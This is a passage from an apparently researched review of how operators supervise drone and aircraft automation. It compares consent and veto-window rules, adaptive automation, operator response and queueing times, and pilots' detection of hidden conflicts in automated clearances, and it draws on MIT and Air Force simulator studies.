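Software mistakes were easier to spot in the MIT simulator than in the Air Force experiments, where participants could find a wrong box or a bad route only by checking. The MIT software armed and fired according to the plan, so it went wrong when the plan was out of date, and participants got a red message and an audible alert whenever their orders changed. They could therefore leave most firings alone and act on the messages. Management by exception looks better in these conditions than it would with software that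 makes mistakes without warning.

Small samples alone could explain some of the disagreement. The MIT experiment had only three people at each level, with a different group for each, so one talented or confused participant could shift a whole condition's average. Scores across all the MIT sessions had a standard deviation of 234 points. If individuals vary that much, the average of three people has a standard error of about 135 points (234 divided by the square root of three). This somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because part of the spread comes from the difference between calm and busy sessions.

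The participants' backgrounds might also matter, since the MIT researchers recruited people with military, flying or drone experience. *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009), a thesis that Liu supervised, tested pilots, air traffic controllers and people from human factors on simulated drone missions under consent and exception. Reynolds found no significant differences among the groups in performance, workload or situation awareness. This does not support the idea that professional background explains the conflicting results, although a null result cannot rule it out.

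The most important difference is probably what the designers delegated. The Air Force software made judgements about images and routes, and participants kept checking those judgements. In the MIT simulator, someone had chosen the targets before the mission, and the software only had to carry out two steps within a few seconds of the right moment. Computers do this much more reliably than people who are busy with something else. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggested keeping the high level of automation for routine tasks, and using a different level or some other safeguard where a mistake would be critical.

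## The case for setting the rule decision by decision

Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion points to a third position, in which neither rule governs a whole mission. A drone inspecting a bridge might turn its camera without waiting for the operator, take a detour unless she objects, and ask for her approval before landing in a car park. Supporters of this position think the argument between consent and exception is too general, because one rule may suit the camera and the other the landing.

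### A level for each stage of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides tasks into four stages, which Cummings and colleagues later adopted. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and each has its own level of automation. A designer worried about out-of-date maps can therefore leave detection and analysis fully automatic and change only the decision stage, so that the software offers three detours and the operator picks one.

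In the model, the designer starts with a trial level for each stage and asks how it would affect the operator's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (failing to check automation because it is usually right) and skills, which can fade without practice. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is, how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and how easily the parts fit together. If a level does badly, the designer tries another.

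The effects on people come first because automation changes people's work as well as taking over some of it. An operator who no longer chooses detours has to check them instead, which may not be easier.

The model helps designers organise the choice but doesn't settle it, because two designers could agree on every fact about a drone and still disagree about how much awareness to give up for a given reduction in workload. Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic doubt in their reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber. They agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the results of automation probably depend on more than how people process information. They want researchers to study the problems that designers of real systems face instead of artificial tasks. Their warning also applies to the Air Force and MIT experiments,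 which took place in simulators.

### Choosing the rule for one decision

A designer's choice between consent and exception depends mainly on how much time there is, who has the relevant information, whether the operator can undo the action, and how reliable the software is.

In 2000, Sheridan and Parasuraman compared human and automatic control by calculating the expected value of each, but they counted only accuracy. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) describe a related model by Inagaki that also accounts for time. If an engine fails just before an airliner reaches the speed beyond which it can no longer stop on the runway, the crew has very little time to respond correctly. Under Inagaki's model, the automation takes over a task when the human cannot respond effectively in time.

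Suppose the operator judges detours correctly 99% of the time and the software 90%. Suppose also that she answers in time for only 80% of detours, and that a late answer is as bad as a wrong one. Consent then produces a good result only 79% of the time, which is worse than leaving the software to decide alone. Exception produces a good result about 97% of the time, because she decides the 80% she reaches in time and the software decides the rest. Consent becomes the better rule if hovering while the drone waits for her answer does little harm.

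The value of the operator's judgement depends on what she knows. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, worked with firefighters and other emergency responders to develop examples for DroneResponse, a system that coordinates several drones. In one, a drone finds a person in a river and must decide whether to ask another drone to deliver a flotation device. The software can estimate whether the device would arrive before the rescue boat. But the boat's crew may know they will arrive sooner than the software expects, and someone watching the video can see whether the victim is conscious, under overhanging branches or already safe on a rock. Any of these facts could make the delivery pointless, which is a reason to ask a person.

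Having a drone fly home automatically when its battery runs low can be the wrong choice, even though the drone has the most direct information about its own charge. Agrawal and colleagues learned from discussions with the US Navy that this can happen when someone has fallen overboard. If no other drone or rescuer is nearby, the drone that finds the victim may do more good by staying until its battery runs out, then landing on the water and serving as a beacon. In their design, the software cancels the flight home in that situation, and a person can restore it.

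The considerations can also conflict. A delay in delivering the flotation device could be fatal, which favours exception, but a drone that carries one device can drop it only once, which favours consent. A designer can split the decision. The second drone sets off at once unless the operator vetoes the flight, and she can still recall it later. Only the drop needs her consent. If the flight takes 90 seconds, she can spend that time looking at the video without delaying the rescue.

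The software's reliability varies with conditions, so a single reliability figure is not enough to set the rule. Agrawal and colleagues would let operators give a drone more permissions when it identifies objects accurately, and withdraw them when it flies in weather that was not in its vision software's training data. They also use the software's confidence that it has found a victim. Once that confidence is high enough, the drone either starts tracking or asks a person first, depending on its permissions.

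In *GURU*, a paper about a control system for engineering and aerospace work, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) point out that a learned model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never encountered. This is a reason to limit that use of confidence. Such a mistake does little harm if the drone follows a floating log for a few seconds, but much more if it drops its only flotation device beside the log.

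### Rerouting, allocating tasks and pointing sensors

These considerations lead to different rules for different decisions, and sometimes for different cases of the same decision:

| Decision | Cost of a late answer | Can the operator undo it? | What she may know | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour over a town by a drone that can hover | Some battery | Partly | What lies below the new route | Consent |
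| Detour over open sea by a fixed-wing drone | Fuel, and perhaps the mission | Mostly | Little that the software lacks | Exception |
| Sharing out search areas after a drone fails | Idle drones or unsearched areas | Yes, with some wasted flying | Which areas matter most | Consent, if requests are infrequent |
| Turning a camera towards a possible victim | The drone may lose sight of the victim | Yes, in seconds | Little at first | Exception |
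| Dropping a flotation device | Possibly a life | No | The victim's condition | Consent, while the drone is on its way |

The two detours show that "rerouting" is too broad a category for one rule. An automatic avoidance manoeuvre also changes the route, but it may leave the operator too little time to approve or veto it.

*A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, by Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues, tested 40 participants in a simulated disaster response. The software assigned search tasks to the drones based on travel time, priority and each drone's suitability. Participants could fix part of the plan, for instance by sending a particular drone to a task, and the software rearranged the rest around that choice. When a drone dropped out, the software made a new plan but left participants to check it, change it if necessary and put it into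 effect.

This arrangement reduced participants' workload and improved their replanning compared with allocating every task by hand. The researchers thought that handing control back after a dropout was crucial if people were to trust the plans. They compared the arrangement with manual control, so the study does not show whether a veto window would have worked as well, but it does show why approval can be useful. The software might send a drone west to a task by the shortest path when the operator would prefer one to approach from the south to get pictures of the ground along the way.

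Consent to new plans becomes a burden if the plans come too often. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* reports an experiment with three rates of replanning, in which rapid replanning could cause high workload and ultimately worse system performance. This was partly because operators differed on when to accept the software's prompts to consider a new plan. A designer could have the software ask for approval only when the new plan is much better than the old one.

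A result from the US Air Force Research Laboratory complicates the case for fully automating sensor movements. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment that compared three ways of switching between the cameras of two distant drones. The first cut straight to the new picture. The second automatically zoomed out to an overhead view and then down to the second drone, in about seven and a half seconds. The third let participants move around the overhead view and choose when to zoom in. The zooming helped participants decide where to move the camera next, and the results favoured letting them control the overhead view. A camera movement is easy to reverse, but directing part of it may also help an operator learn where she is looking. The researchers caution that a longer automatic pause at the overhead view might have worked as well.

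### When the levels do not match

Choosing a rule for each kind of decision assumes that the operator can remember which rule applies to each. With two rules and six kinds of decision, there are 64 possible combinations, and she may have to recall the current one while four drones need her attention.

The Air Force laboratory studied a version of this problem between 2008 and 2013 with a simulator called ALOA (Adaptive Levels of Autonomy), which lets researchers set the automation of each task separately. In the first experiment, participants planned routes for one or three drones at different levels of automation. They took longer when automation was high, because they spent time checking a router that sometimes made mistakes. Ruff and Calhoun conclude that such software needs an efficient way to show the reasons for its proposals.

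In the next experiment, whenever new imaging tasks arrived, participants divided them among the drones and then changed the routes to match. Each step had either low automation, which required more selections by hand, or high automation, which made many of them automatically. Participants finished both steps faster when the two automation levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. High automation also left them more time to analyse images, their most frequent task.

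Because participants had reported a fairly low workload, the laboratory repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Similar levels of automation across tasks again led to better performance on several of them. Ruff and Calhoun see this as evidence of mode errors. They warn that finely adjusting the level for each task could cancel the benefit of automating the task.

An operator who works under both consent and exception can mistake either rule for the other. She can let a bad proposal through because she takes a veto window for a consent request, or ignore a good proposal because she believes the drone will carry it out, in which case the drone hovers until she notices. The first mistake is more dangerous, and the second is more likely to go unreported.

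The evidence for mode errors is indirect, however, because someone who knows how both tasks are set could still lose time switching between doing one and checking the other. The experiments also compared more manual work with less, so they did not isolate the difference between consent and exception. That difference might cause more confusion, since a veto window and an expiring consent request look similar.

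In the harder experiment, participants with the highly automated router also showed complacency, missing an error that followed a series of correct routes. The router's reliability made less difference at the lower level of automation, where participants did more of the work. Participants in the first experiment had lost time checking the router, while some in the harder one apparently stopped checking it closely. A designer who moves a decision to a higher level of automation therefore cannot count on both saving the operator's time and keeping her scrutiny.

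### Fewer rules and clearer displays

One way to address the problem of mixed levels is to use fewer levels. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, describes a five-mode scale in place of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. Consent and veto are two of the five modes. Some aircraft operators recognise only three levels.

A shorter scale does not help much if the operator still has to remember a separate setting for each decision. Giving whole groups of decisions the same rule would help more. For example, a drone could ask before doing anything it cannot take back and announce everything else, a rule the operator can learn in one sentence. The ALOA results suggest a different grouping, with the same rule for consecutive tasks, such as dividing up the work and planning the routes. The two groupings can conflict when a reversible step leads to an irreversible one,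 as with the flotation device.

Any grouping also puts some decisions under a rule that does not suit them, and the designer has to weigh that loss against the confusion that grouping prevents. Ruff and Calhoun do not settle whether intermediate levels of automation would cause fewer errors than a mix of high and low levels, or what would make a level for one task equivalent to a level for another.

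Grosvenor and colleagues favour a fixed division of authority. In GURU, which their company MSBAI built, learned models propose actions. A separate rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits, and a validated solver or algorithm makes the final check on whether it is physically sound. People set the goals and constraints, approve consequential actions and can override the system. Because this division is fixed, a busy operator does not have to check whether the software has gained new powers since she last looked. The company emphasises results about the software, such as raising the share of airflow simulations that ran successfully on unfamiliar aircraft shapes from under 1% to 74%. These results do not show how well people supervise such a system.

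A designer who wants to keep several rules can instead make the current one obvious. The screen might show "Drone A will turn at 14:03:20 unless you cancel" for a veto window and "Drone A will keep hovering until you approve" for a consent request, in different colours and positions. The operator can read what will happen if she does nothing, so she does not need to remember a setting.

The Air Force laboratory has some evidence that better displays help. It built a timeline with one bar for each of four vehicles, on which operators could see and change the vehicles' missions. Participants did better with the timeline on all twelve types of task, and significantly better on eight. They improved even on tasks in other windows, perhaps because the timeline freed some of their attention. But the timeline showed the vehicles' schedules, and the experiment did not test whether showing the rule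 in force prevents mode errors.

### Changing the rule during the mission

The approach described so far keeps the rule for each decision fixed throughout a flight. But an operator who can approve every detour in a quiet hour may be unable to do so when a storm arrives. An adaptive system would change its level of automation by itself, whereas an adaptable one lets the operator change it.

The ALOA researchers tried adaptive automation on the image analysis task. The software tracked each participant's performance on five types of task, raised the level of automation when performance fell and lowered it when performance was good. Participants analysed images better than with a fixed level, and they did better on other tasks too. They also preferred the adaptive version and felt it reduced their workload.

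But the level of automation rose more often than it fell. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that participants performed so well with more automation that it became harder to meet the threshold for reducing it. This could leave an operator at the level where she is most likely to become complacent. The design standard of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, requires that users have an active role through meaningful tasks, whatever the level of automation. The ALOA researchers therefore made it easier for the level to fall than to rise. With that change, participants spent more time at lower levels and still analysed images faster and more accurately than with a fixed level.

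The software may not need to measure performance at all. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) split 24 participants into two groups and changed the level of automation according to performance in one and elapsed time in the other. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, so the benefit may come from the change itself, which could keep people alert. But the performance-based group also had significantly more changes, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers recommend a follow-up in which each participant in one group receives the same changes as a partner in the other.

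*Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures of Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier flight-simulation study in which some participants monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. They later noticed more automation errors than participants whose monitoring was automatic throughout, which gives some support to the idea that varying how much is automated helps. A drone could similarly require consent for some routine detours that it would normally only announce, to keep the operator in practice.

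Adaptable automation reduces one source of mode errors, because the operator is more likely to remember a setting she chose herself. In another ALOA experiment, participants sometimes controlled the automation level for image analysis and sometimes left it to the software. When they controlled it, they were slightly better at detecting unexpected changes but took slightly longer over the images. Ruff and Calhoun think choosing the level kept participants involved but added to their work.

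This experiment is also one of the few in which participants could choose between consent and exception. Highly extraverted participants chose exception, where they had to respond only to veto the software's recommendation, while less extraverted ones chose consent. The correlation was very strong, although the laboratory had measured many personality traits across these experiments and some of its samples were small. One of its earlier experiments, with 12 participants, found links between personality and performance that varied from task to task.

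Trust may also influence the choice. Zhang and colleagues asked ten drone experts to watch videos of simulated parcel deliveries by six or twelve drones and rate who should do each part of the job, from 0 (only the human) to 100 (only the automation). The average rating was 84 for departure and flying the route, and 66 for delivery, which was not significantly different from no preference. Experts who trusted the automation more wanted it to do more of the departure, delivery and return. Perceived workload did not predict preferences for any part.

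Participants also rated who should decide how to allocate each part. They leaned towards the automation for departure, delivery and return, but had no clear preference for planning before take-off. The study measured what a few people wanted after watching videos, not how well they supervised drones, and its tests treated each person's two ratings as if they came from different people. Even so, its results are a reason for designers to be cautious about adaptable automation. An operator's trust or temperament is a poor guide to whether a dropped parcel can be recovered or whether she has time to check the landing site. A designer could let her choose the rule for camera movements and ordinary detours, but fix it in advance for actions that nobody can undo.

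## How long operators take to answer

A designer who sets the rule for a decision before the flight needs to know roughly how long the operator will take to answer. If the operator usually needs 40 seconds and the veto window lasts 15, the drone effectively acts alone. If the drone needs the operator's consent, it may spend much of those 40 seconds hovering.

### The parts of the delay

The delay between a request and its answer can have five parts. The operator has to notice the request, finish work she has already started, remind herself what this vehicle is doing, decide, and enter her reply.

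In the crane example, drone A's request waited 11 seconds while the operator finished with drone B. Her six-second check included finding drone A on the map, recalling its route and judging the detour. Pressing the button took a moment. She turned to the request as soon as she was free, so noticing it added no delay. If she had started watching drone C's video, the request might have gone unread for another minute.

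Different parts of the response time need different remedies. An alert sound helps the operator notice a request, but it doesn't shorten the queue as fewer vehicles or simpler requests would. A bigger button saves a fraction of a second. A display that shows where the vehicle was going and the reason for the requested turn can speed up both recall and judgement.

Mitchell and colleagues grouped these delays into three because their software could not measure all five parts separately. The groups were the time a drone waited because its operator had not noticed that it needed her, the time it waited while she dealt with another drone, and the time she spent working on it. The last, which they call interaction wait time, covers recalling, deciding and replying.

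### How much of the waiting went unnoticed

In the MIT strike simulation, drones in need of attention waited for these lengths of time, on average across all the 30-minute sessions:

| Reason for waiting | Average per session | Range across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The operator had not noticed | 264 s | 10–831 s |
| The operator was busy with another drone | 35 s | 0–182 s |
| The operator was working on this drone | 82 s | 19–299 s |

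These are totals for a whole session, so they do not show how long a single request took. They add up to 380 seconds, more than the 346 seconds of total wait time, because two drones could wait for different reasons at the same time, and the total counts that time only once.

Loss of situation awareness, where the operator had not noticed the waiting drone, made up 63% of waiting time in the calm sessions and 72% in the busy ones, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.116). The queue's share rose significantly, from 5% to 11% (p = 0.047). Participants spent about as long working on waiting drones in both kinds of session, so this work made up a smaller share of waiting time as the other two kinds of waiting grew.

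The figures for unnoticed waiting depend on how the researchers classified waiting time. They assumed that a participant was attending to whichever drone she had selected. If she had selected the waiting drone, they counted the time as interaction. If she was busy with another drone and turned to the waiting one soon afterwards, they counted it as queueing. They counted all other waiting time as lost situation awareness. This last category, the largest, could therefore include time when a participant knew that a drone was waiting but was still thinking about what to do.

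Much of this waiting also happened without an explicit request. Participants forgot to order a drone to fire, or let one fly through a threat area without redirecting it. A proposal that appears with a sound and a countdown is harder to miss, so the 63% and 72% figures probably overstate how much of the delay in answering proposals comes from not noticing them.

An operator may not notice an alert. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish between watching for alerts, when a person expects interruptions, and concentrating on a task, when she becomes less sensitive to other events. Supervising several drones requires both, and an operator who is replanning one drone's route is less likely to notice a message from another.

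The display can make this worse. Many participants with the colour-coded timeline rarely looked at the map, and some flew their drones straight through threats that the map showed. Some also tried to fire because the timeline showed that a target was due, then found the drone circling over a different target. Participants without the timeline had to compare the schedule with the mission clock on the map display, so they often switched between the two screens. A proposal should therefore appear where the operator is already looking, which may not be where the designer expects.

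Sessions with more unnoticed waiting had much lower scores, with a correlation of −0.89. The correlations were weaker for queueing (−0.59) and interaction (−0.26, not significant). Part of the correlation for unnoticed waiting comes from how the task was scored and timed, since a missed target both lost the participant points and added 30 seconds of wait time. But the pattern also fits the researchers' explanation that unnoticed waiting mattered most because it lasted longest. Queues and interactions happened more often, but a drone that nobody had noticed waited many times longer on average than one whose operator was already working on it.

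Mitchell and colleagues expected better training and a better interface to reduce unnoticed waiting, but they thought it would remain the largest part of the total wait. A trained crew on a real mission would have more time between events than participants had in the sped-up simulation, but it would also have more time to get bored, which can reduce situation awareness too.

### Recalling, deciding and replying

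In their paper on predicting how many vehicles one person can control, Cummings and Mitchell, at MIT, could not determine how much of the 82 seconds of interaction was spent recalling what the drone was doing. Their software recorded when a participant selected a drone and when she gave it a command, but not when she understood its situation. They suggest that physiological measurements or a more carefully designed scenario might reveal that moment. Recall probably takes longer if the operator has not looked at the drone for a while, so a delay in noticing a request may also make it take longer to answer.

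Deciding takes longest when operators have to work out the solution themselves. Participants spent less interaction time on waiting drones in the two most automated conditions than in the other two. Under management by exception, automatic firing removed much of the work. Under either consent or exception, operators should also deal with a proposal more quickly than an open question, because they only have to judge it.

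A separate measurement better shows how long a single answer took. About every two minutes, a simulated commander asked MIT participants a question in the chat window, such as how many targets were due in the next five minutes. Each answer was a number of at most four keystrokes, so typing took little time. Responses took 36.7 seconds on average (the report's table gives no unit, but seconds is the only plausible one), and session averages ranged from 21 to 59 seconds.

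The chat was last on the participants' list of six priorities, so they would presumably have been quicker to answer a question about firing a weapon. Still, the average reply to a fairly simple question would have come after a 30-second veto window had closed.

The Air Force participants in the second study of 2004, who also had four drones, took only about 12 seconds to judge an image and seven to judge a route. The proposals they reviewed appeared in fixed places on the screen, came one after another throughout the mission, and required the same kind of judgement every time. An operator who checks images almost continuously has little time to forget what she is looking for. If drones seldom needed a decision, their operator would have less work but might take longer to answer each time.

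For entering the reply, none of these experiments gives a separate time. One click on a veto box should take a second or two.

### What waiting does to the number of vehicles

Researchers on ground robots had already proposed a formula for the largest number of vehicles that one person can control, which they call fan-out:

*fan-out* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

Here *NT* is neglect time, how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and *IT* is interaction time, how long the operator needs to correct it. If each drone can fly alone for 160 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 9. While the operator deals with one drone, the other eight can fly unattended.

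This assumes that she turns to each drone the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the wait time *WT*, made up of queueing and unnoticed waiting:

*fan-out* = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If each drone waits 20 seconds before she gets to it, the fan-out falls from 9 to 5.

Cummings and Mitchell applied both formulas to the busy sessions of the MIT experiment. Counting wait time reduced the predicted capacities by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. The reduction was smallest under management by exception, where participants still failed to notice when a drone needed a new plan.

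In the nine-drone example, an average wait of about 14 seconds would produce a 36% fall, and one of about a minute a 67% fall. Modest delays matter because the interaction time they add to is short.

All 12 participants controlled four drones, so the formula's percentages for other fleet sizes are extrapolations. The formula also counts each second a drone waits as a second of work for the operator, even when she was using that second to help another drone. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction, and warn against applying particular numbers to other tasks.

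They also cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If each drone in the example needs 20 seconds of attention every three minutes, nine drones would keep the operator busy all the time, and the seventh would take her past 70%.

### How often operators can be asked

The load on the operator depends on how often the software requests a decision and how long she takes to answer. Cummings, How and colleagues at MIT studied this in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, using a simulator in which one person supervises a mixed group of unmanned vehicles that search for targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. The operator decides which tasks belong in the plan and must approve every weapon launch. The vehicles divide the tasks among themselves by bidding, and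 they can swap tasks or return for fuel without her approval.

The planning software can produce a new plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in under a second. People take minutes or hours to solve such problems, so the operator can only compare the new plan with the current one. If the software showed her every improvement it found, she would spend all her time comparing plans.

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* compared prompting operators every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. When a prompt was due and the software had found a plan that it rated better, a button turned green and a sound played. The operator could open a display comparing the two plans, then accept the new one, reject it or try to change it. She could also ask for a new plan at any time. If she ignored the prompt, the vehicles carried on with the last plan she had approved.

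Workload rose and performance fell as prompts became more frequent, but few participants were willing to wait the full 120 seconds for a new plan. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) also reports that about 35% of participants reported frustration with the planner and at least a third ignored the set intervals.

Participants who worked with the prompts performed better and had a lower workload than those who ignored them and asked for new plans at their own pace. This does not show that following prompts improves performance, because the two groups probably differed in other ways. Participants who had played video games cooperated more with the software, and those with a negative attitude to drones tended to do worse.

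In the follow-up experiment, Clare and colleagues gave 29 people a dial that could set the time between prompts anywhere from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, which began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Participants used the dial in 62% of the sessions.

| Interval at the start | Average interval over the session | Participants who never changed it |
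|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 65 s | 12 of 29 |
| 45 s | 70 s | 13 of 29 |
| 120 s | 102 s | 8 of 29 |

(The averages leave out the ten sessions in which a participant turned the prompts off.)

Participants lengthened short starting intervals between prompts and shortened long ones, but their settings did not converge. They found the fewest targets, and tracked them for the least time, in sessions that started at 30 seconds. They destroyed the most hostile targets in sessions that started at 45 seconds. Being able to change the interval did not improve overall performance, but it evened out workload across the starting intervals.

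The average time between participants' openings of the plan comparison did not differ significantly across the three starting intervals. If participants looked at new plans about equally often, the extra plans cannot easily explain why the 30-second sessions went worse. The alerts themselves may have distracted participants, even when they did not act on them.

The experiments measured how often operators could handle prompts but did not report how long each answer took. A rate that is too high for one kind of proposal may suit another. The Air Force participants received proposals far more often than any MIT participant, but each needed only a quick check of one picture or one route. The MIT participants had the bigger job of comparing two plans for a whole group of vehicles, and they also had to identify targets, approve launches and answer messages. The useful measure is the number of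 requests multiplied by the time each one takes.

### A worked example of the queue

The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. Each drone sends a request every three minutes on average, at random moments. The operator takes 20 seconds on average to handle one, and her handling times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. She notices every request immediately and answers them one at a time, in order of arrival.

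This is the same textbook queue that showed how waits shrink when an operator has less to do. With *N* drones, the share of requests that she answers within *w* seconds is:

1 − e^(−*w*(1/20 − *N*/180))

| Drones | Share of time she is busy | Average time to answer | Answered within 30 s | Window needed to answer 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 23 s | 74% | 67 s |
| 4 | 44% | 36 s | 57% | 108 s |
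| 7 | 78% | 90 s | 28% | 270 s |

The operator misses a quarter of the 30-second windows with only one drone, mainly because some requests take longer than 30 seconds to judge. With seven drones, she misses most of the windows even though she is free for more than a fifth of the time, because requests arrive in bunches and can expire while she works through them. With nine drones, she would be busy all the time and the queue would grow without limit.

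The share the operator misses is *q* in the formula for comparing the two rules. In the landing example, management by exception with a 30-second window would save about four minutes per proposal with one drone and eleven minutes with seven.

If the operator took ten seconds on average to handle a request instead of 20, she would answer 84% of the requests from seven drones in time, up from 28%. If she still averaged 20 seconds but always took ten seconds to notice a request, the share answered in time would drop to 59% for one drone, 43% for four and 20% for seven.

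Some of the model's assumptions make the queue look worse than it would be. The drones keep sending requests while earlier ones wait. If each drone instead waited for an answer, then sent its next request three minutes later on average, the operator would answer 78%, 66% and 51% of requests in time. The figure for seven drones almost doubles, so the model is least reliable for large fleets. The modelled operator also works through requests whose windows have closed, whereas a sensible operator under management by exception would skip them and turn to an action she could still stop.

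The exponential distribution may be too pessimistic as well. With an average of 11.7 seconds, it predicts that 28% of the Air Force participants' image checks would take longer than 15 seconds and 3% would take longer than 40. In the experiment, the software acted on 12.4% of the images with the 15-second window and on 1% with the 40-second one. Participants may have hurried when the window was short, which would explain part of the gap, but their response times probably also varied less than the model assumes.

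In the busy MIT sessions, most of the queueing time in the active condition came from a few long queues late in the session. An operator whose requests bunch up like this would miss more response windows than the average request rate suggests.

### How long the windows have been

The veto windows in Patriot and in the Air Force and MIT simulators lasted between 10 and 40 seconds.

Among these simulator studies, only the Air Force's second experiment of 2004 varied the length of the window, and its two settings cannot show at what length operators start to rush or miss too many decisions. The MIT researchers used a single length, so their experiment cannot show whether participants would have used the veto boxes more if they had appeared earlier. Neither laboratory varied window length and the number of drones together, although the queue example suggests that a window long enough for one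 drone may be far too short for seven.

Designers can sometimes give operators more time than these figures suggest. The crane leaves only 19 seconds because the drone has just detected it. The firing time of a scheduled strike is known well in advance, so the software could announce the strike minutes earlier. The operator could then check it during a quiet moment, and a long queue would matter less. However, an earlier announcement has more time to go out of date. If an order calling off the target arrives after she has checked the strike, the software has to alert her that the proposal she accepted is no longer current.

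## Whether operators catch a wrong proposal

Extra time helps only if the operator uses it to find mistakes. In the crane example, the operator took six seconds to check the detour against the map. If she checks only that the new route clears the crane, she will approve a path over the school playground even with a full minute to decide.

Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them bad, and the operator leaves 30% of all proposals unanswered. She checks 35 of the bad ones and never looks at the other 15. If she misses one in five of those she checks, seven bad actions go ahead under management by consent and 22 under management by exception. If she misses four in five, the figures are 28 and 43.

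Consent prevents 15 more bad actions than exception in both cases, because the difference comes entirely from the unanswered proposals. This assumes she checks equally well under both rules. When she checks poorly, the number of bad actions she prevents falls from 43 to 22 under consent and from 28 to seven under exception. Poor checking is therefore no reason to prefer exception to consent, but it is a reason to expect less protection from both.

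### Hidden conflicts in the cockpit

In a 2001 experiment, Olson and Sarter tested how well people check an automated system's proposals under management by consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions and permissions from air traffic control. The automation proposed to carry out each clearance, and the pilots could refuse. Every descent contained a different hidden conflict, either in the clearance or in the way the automation would implement it.

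Olson and Sarter (1999) had already sorted such conflicts into types in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. The table adds an invented drone equivalent for each type.

| Conflict | In the cockpit | For a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance breaks a regulation or another constraint on the flight | A proposed search area overlaps a no-fly zone |
| Impossible goal | The clearance contradicts the aircraft's current state, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above it | The plan needs 12 minutes of flight from a battery with eight minutes left |
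| Implementation | The automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the task in an undesirable way | The detour avoids the crane but also cancels the altitude limit for the rest of the flight |

The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let through actions they could have refused. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

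The pilots were professionals who knew the aircraft. The experiment may even have overstated how well they catch conflicts, since bad clearances are much rarer on ordinary flights, and a pilot who has found something wrong in the first two descents has reason to look harder in the third. The experiment tested only consent, so it cannot show whether the same pilots would have caught more or fewer conflicts with a veto window.

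The researchers also varied the display between text and graphics. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) is a doctoral thesis that appears to report the same experiment. Its summary lists four contributors to poor detection: the type of conflict, time pressure, high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation. It does not list display format as a contributor.

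The result about trust in air traffic control makes sense, because a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question the clearance. It could also apply to drones whenever the software passes on someone else's order. An operator might accept a bad flight plan because she trusts the commander who assigned the task, even though the software chose the route.

The result about low trust in the automation is more surprising, since people usually worry about operators who trust machines too much. Pilots who distrust the automation may use it less and so know less about what it will do. Or they may have spent their time checking whether the machine had entered the clearance correctly and thought less about whether the clearance made sense. The thesis summary doesn't favor either guess.

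### Why the pilots missed them

A person can detect a conflict in two ways. Something on the display, such as a flashing warning, may attract her attention, or she may predict what the automation should do and notice when it does something else. Olson concluded that both had failed. The pilots had difficulty predicting what the automation would do, and the automation gave them poor feedback about its goals and actions.

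The pilots habitually checked only for what they expected, which may explain why they found it hardest to catch the automation doing too much. A drone operator who expects a right turn will notice if the proposal leaves it out. If the proposal includes the turn but also cancels the altitude limit, she would find the extra change only by looking at a setting she had no reason to think about.

Operators may miss an error even when they look at the right screen. Olson's 2001 review of cockpit automation describes a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Olson adds that automated systems often give plenty of feedback about what they are doing but little about why, which makes it hard for pilots to tell a mistake from a justified action.

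Operators can also be less able to judge a result when the computer has done the preparatory work. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson cites, probably the same experiment again, one system loaded clearances into the flight computers automatically. Pilots using it knew less about the current state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some reacted late or tried to fix the autopilot, which they presumed was faulty. A pilot who enters the altitude by hand has to read the number and may compare it with the altimeter.

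Time pressure makes these problems worse. Olson summarises research in which people short of time used less of the available information, relied more on the sources they considered most important and stuck to a single strategy. An operator with four seconds left to veto a detour would probably check whether it misses the crane and ignore everything else about it.

The crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows how long a large error can go unnoticed. The crew had accepted a late change of approach and were in a hurry. They entered "R" for a beacon called Rozo, but the computer's database used that letter for a different beacon, about 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The aircraft began to turn towards the wrong beacon while descending among mountains, and the crew took almost a minute to realise they were nearly 180 degrees off course.

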